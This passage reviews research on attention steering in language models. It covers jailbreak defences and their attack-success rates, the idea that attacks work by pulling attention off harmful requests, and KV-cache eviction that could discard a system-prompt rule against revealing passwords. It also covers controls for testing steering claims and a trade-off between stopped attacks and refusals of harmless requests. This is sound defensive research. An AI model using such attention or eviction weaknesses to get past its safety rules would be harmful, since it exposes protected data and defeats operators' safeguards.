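Sharpening counteracts slipping in the top row and worsens it in the bottom row, yet Hu and colleagues count both as ways to stop an attack. If attention concentrates on the request, they expect the model to detect the harm and refuse. If attention concentrates on the surrounding text, they expect the model to fail to process the request and therefore not give a harmful answer. Either could happen, but the second expectation conflicts with their explanation of jailbreaks, in which less attention to the request leads to compliance.

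Hu and colleagues would expect attack success to drop whichever way attention moved, so a drop can't confirm the explanation. Their main results for the defence include attack success and answer quality but not the attention ratio, so they don't show which effect was more common.

The defence itself worked moderately well. The table gives averages over four models. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers over an older model's on ordinary requests.

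| Defence | Attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Attention Sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

Token Highlighter did slightly better on both measures, so sharpening's main advantage is that it needs no extra computation. SmoothLLM gave worse answers but stopped many more attacks. Hu and colleagues say they tuned the other defences to match their own defence's attack success rate, but this clearly didn't happen for SmoothLLM.

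The success rate against the undefended model is 100% by design, because the test used only prompts that had already succeeded against it. Such prompts may depend on fine details of the model's computation, in which case almost any disturbance would make some of them fail. A control that disturbed attention equally strongly but at random would show how much of the drop was due to sharpening.

A direct test of the explanation would restore only the attention to the request. In the head where the request's share of attention fell from 0.40 to 0.12, adding about 1.6 to the scores of the request's tokens before the softmax would bring the share back to 0.40. If attention slipping causes compliance, the model should start refusing again. The opposite experiment would lower attention to a harmful request that has no attack around it and check whether the model complies.

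### Moving attention without a benefit

An intervention can also shift attention as intended without improving the model. In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya tested whether models would handle context better if they attended more to function words, which they define as articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They added a bias of up to 2 to these tokens' attention scores in all heads and layers of four models. A bias of 2 raised average attention to function words five tokens back by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama 3.2 1B.

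GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant benefit. OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse at longer distances, so the net effect was near zero. Llama 3.2 3B got worse by up to 5 points. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what the model computes at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive.

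That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. It tested only base models, without chat training, of at most 3.2 billion parameters, and the Llama results come from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya verified the shift only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the missing benefits were at 40 tokens or more.

The shift was also surprisingly small. A bias of 2 more than quadruples an attention share of 10%. In a single head, it would raise attention to function words by only about 20% if they already held roughly 80% of it. Either attention had little room to increase, or the intervention was weaker than a bias of 2 should be.

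It is also unclear what improved or got worse. The main text reports changes in "degradation", which it defines elsewhere as the decline of attention with distance. If the term means the same thing here, the experiment didn't measure the model's predictions.

A separate memory test by Dangal and Shakya doesn't settle whether attention is linked to retrieval. They placed a fact among three similar ones and checked whether the model ranked the right name first. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and Llama 3.2 1B in 58.5%. Attention declined more steeply in Llama, so its worse retrieval is what a link would predict, although Dangal and Shakya argue that the result contradicts one. Their better evidence is that both models retrieved more accurately at longer distances, where attention was weaker, but the spacing between the facts also changed.

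Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026), in *Concept-Grounded Attention*, found a case where attention only seemed to move. They tried to direct the attention of flan-t5-small, a small language model, to the evidence needed to answer a question by adding a bias to the attention scores in two of its layers. The bias was based on a graph of the concepts in the retrieved documents. With the bias on, token pairs linked to the right evidence received 2.76 times as much attention as pairs linked to distracting concepts.

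When Duggal and colleagues switched the bias off, the ratio was still 2.76, so the preference was already present in the original model. The trained bias averaged 0.002, about 1/2,000 of the standard deviation of the attention scores (4.30), and changed none of the 200 answers. Without the test with the bias off, the ratio of 2.76 would have looked like good evidence that the method worked.

Making the bias stronger didn't help, as the next table shows.

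| Strength relative to the trained bias | Answers changed (of 200) | F1 | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.188 | 2.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.188 | 2.76 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.190 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | 122 | 0.157 | 2.26 |
| 10,000 | 136 | 0.111 | 2.45 |

A strong bias changed many answers but mostly did not improve them. It never raised the attention ratio, perhaps because it also boosted distracting concepts. The attention scores therefore affected the model's output, but this bias changed them in an unhelpful way. The result is evidence against this way of choosing targets, not against steering in general, and it comes from a weak model that answered few questions correctly.

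### Discarding cached tokens

Whether attention tracks importance also matters for methods that save memory. A language model stores the key and value of every earlier token in a cache to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with the length of the text. Some methods, such as H2O and SnapKV, shrink the cache by discarding tokens that have received little attention. Dangal and Shakya warn that these methods may discard tokens the model still needs.

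They didn't test this, and it doesn't follow from their experiment. A lack of benefit from giving a token more attention doesn't show that removing a token with little attention does harm. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's finding that raw attention gave the worst ranking of tokens to remove supports the warning more directly. Duggal and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. When they compared only token pairs at similar distances, the attention ratio fell from 2.76 to 2.03, so part of the apparent preference for relevant evidence was a preference for nearby text.

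Past attention may not predict which tokens a model will need later, which is a safety problem for methods that discard tokens by accumulated attention. Suppose a system prompt includes a rule against revealing passwords, and the user spends an hour asking about recipes. The rule may receive almost no attention during that hour, and such a method could remove it just before someone asks for a password. Later tokens may have copied some of the rule's content, but operators shouldn't rely on that. As a simple precaution, they can exempt the system prompt from removal and test refusals both at the start of a conversation and after the cache has been trimmed.

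### Controls for a steering claim

To show that steering improved a model by directing its attention to a particular text, researchers need five controls:

1. **Verified shift.** They should measure attention with steering on and off, on the same inputs and at the distances where they expect the benefit. Duggal and colleagues' comparison is a good model.
2. **Dose response.** They should vary the strength and plot behaviour against the share of attention actually achieved, since the same setting can have different effects in different heads.
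3. **Sham target.** They should boost other text of similar length and initial attention, such as a neutral sentence in the system prompt. If refusals rise just as much, the content of the safety instruction isn't the reason.
4. **Matched change elsewhere.** They should disturb the model by a similar amount without directing attention to any text, for instance by adding a random vector to the outputs of the same layers. The high score of random steering on harmful requests shows why this matters.
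5. **Behavioural outcome.** They should judge the model's written answers, to harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

Steering attention toward the sham target takes it away from the real one. If a safety instruction and a neutral passage each hold 0.10 of a head's attention, a bias of 2 on the neutral passage lowers the instruction's share to about 0.06. That could reduce refusals and make the real steering look better. The researchers should therefore compare both conditions with the unsteered model, not just with each other.

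A dose response alone isn't enough either, because damage to a model also tends to grow with the strength of an intervention. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) offer a useful design, although they optimise a safety instruction instead of steering attention. They vary how strongly the optimisation penalises the instruction's effect on harmless requests, and at each of 16 settings they measure both successful attacks and refusals of harmless requests. They also test the model without the instruction. In Gemma 3 1B, removing it raised attack success from 13.8% to 26.5% but lowered refusals of harmless requests from 19.6% to 11.6%.

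A steering method should be judged by how often attacks succeed and how often the model refuses harmless requests. If it reduces attack success only by making the model refuse more of everything, a stricter system prompt might do the same with less effort. Steering is worth the extra effort if, at the same rate of refusing harmless requests, it stops more attacks than the best prompt, including attacks by people who know which text the operator makes the model attend to more.
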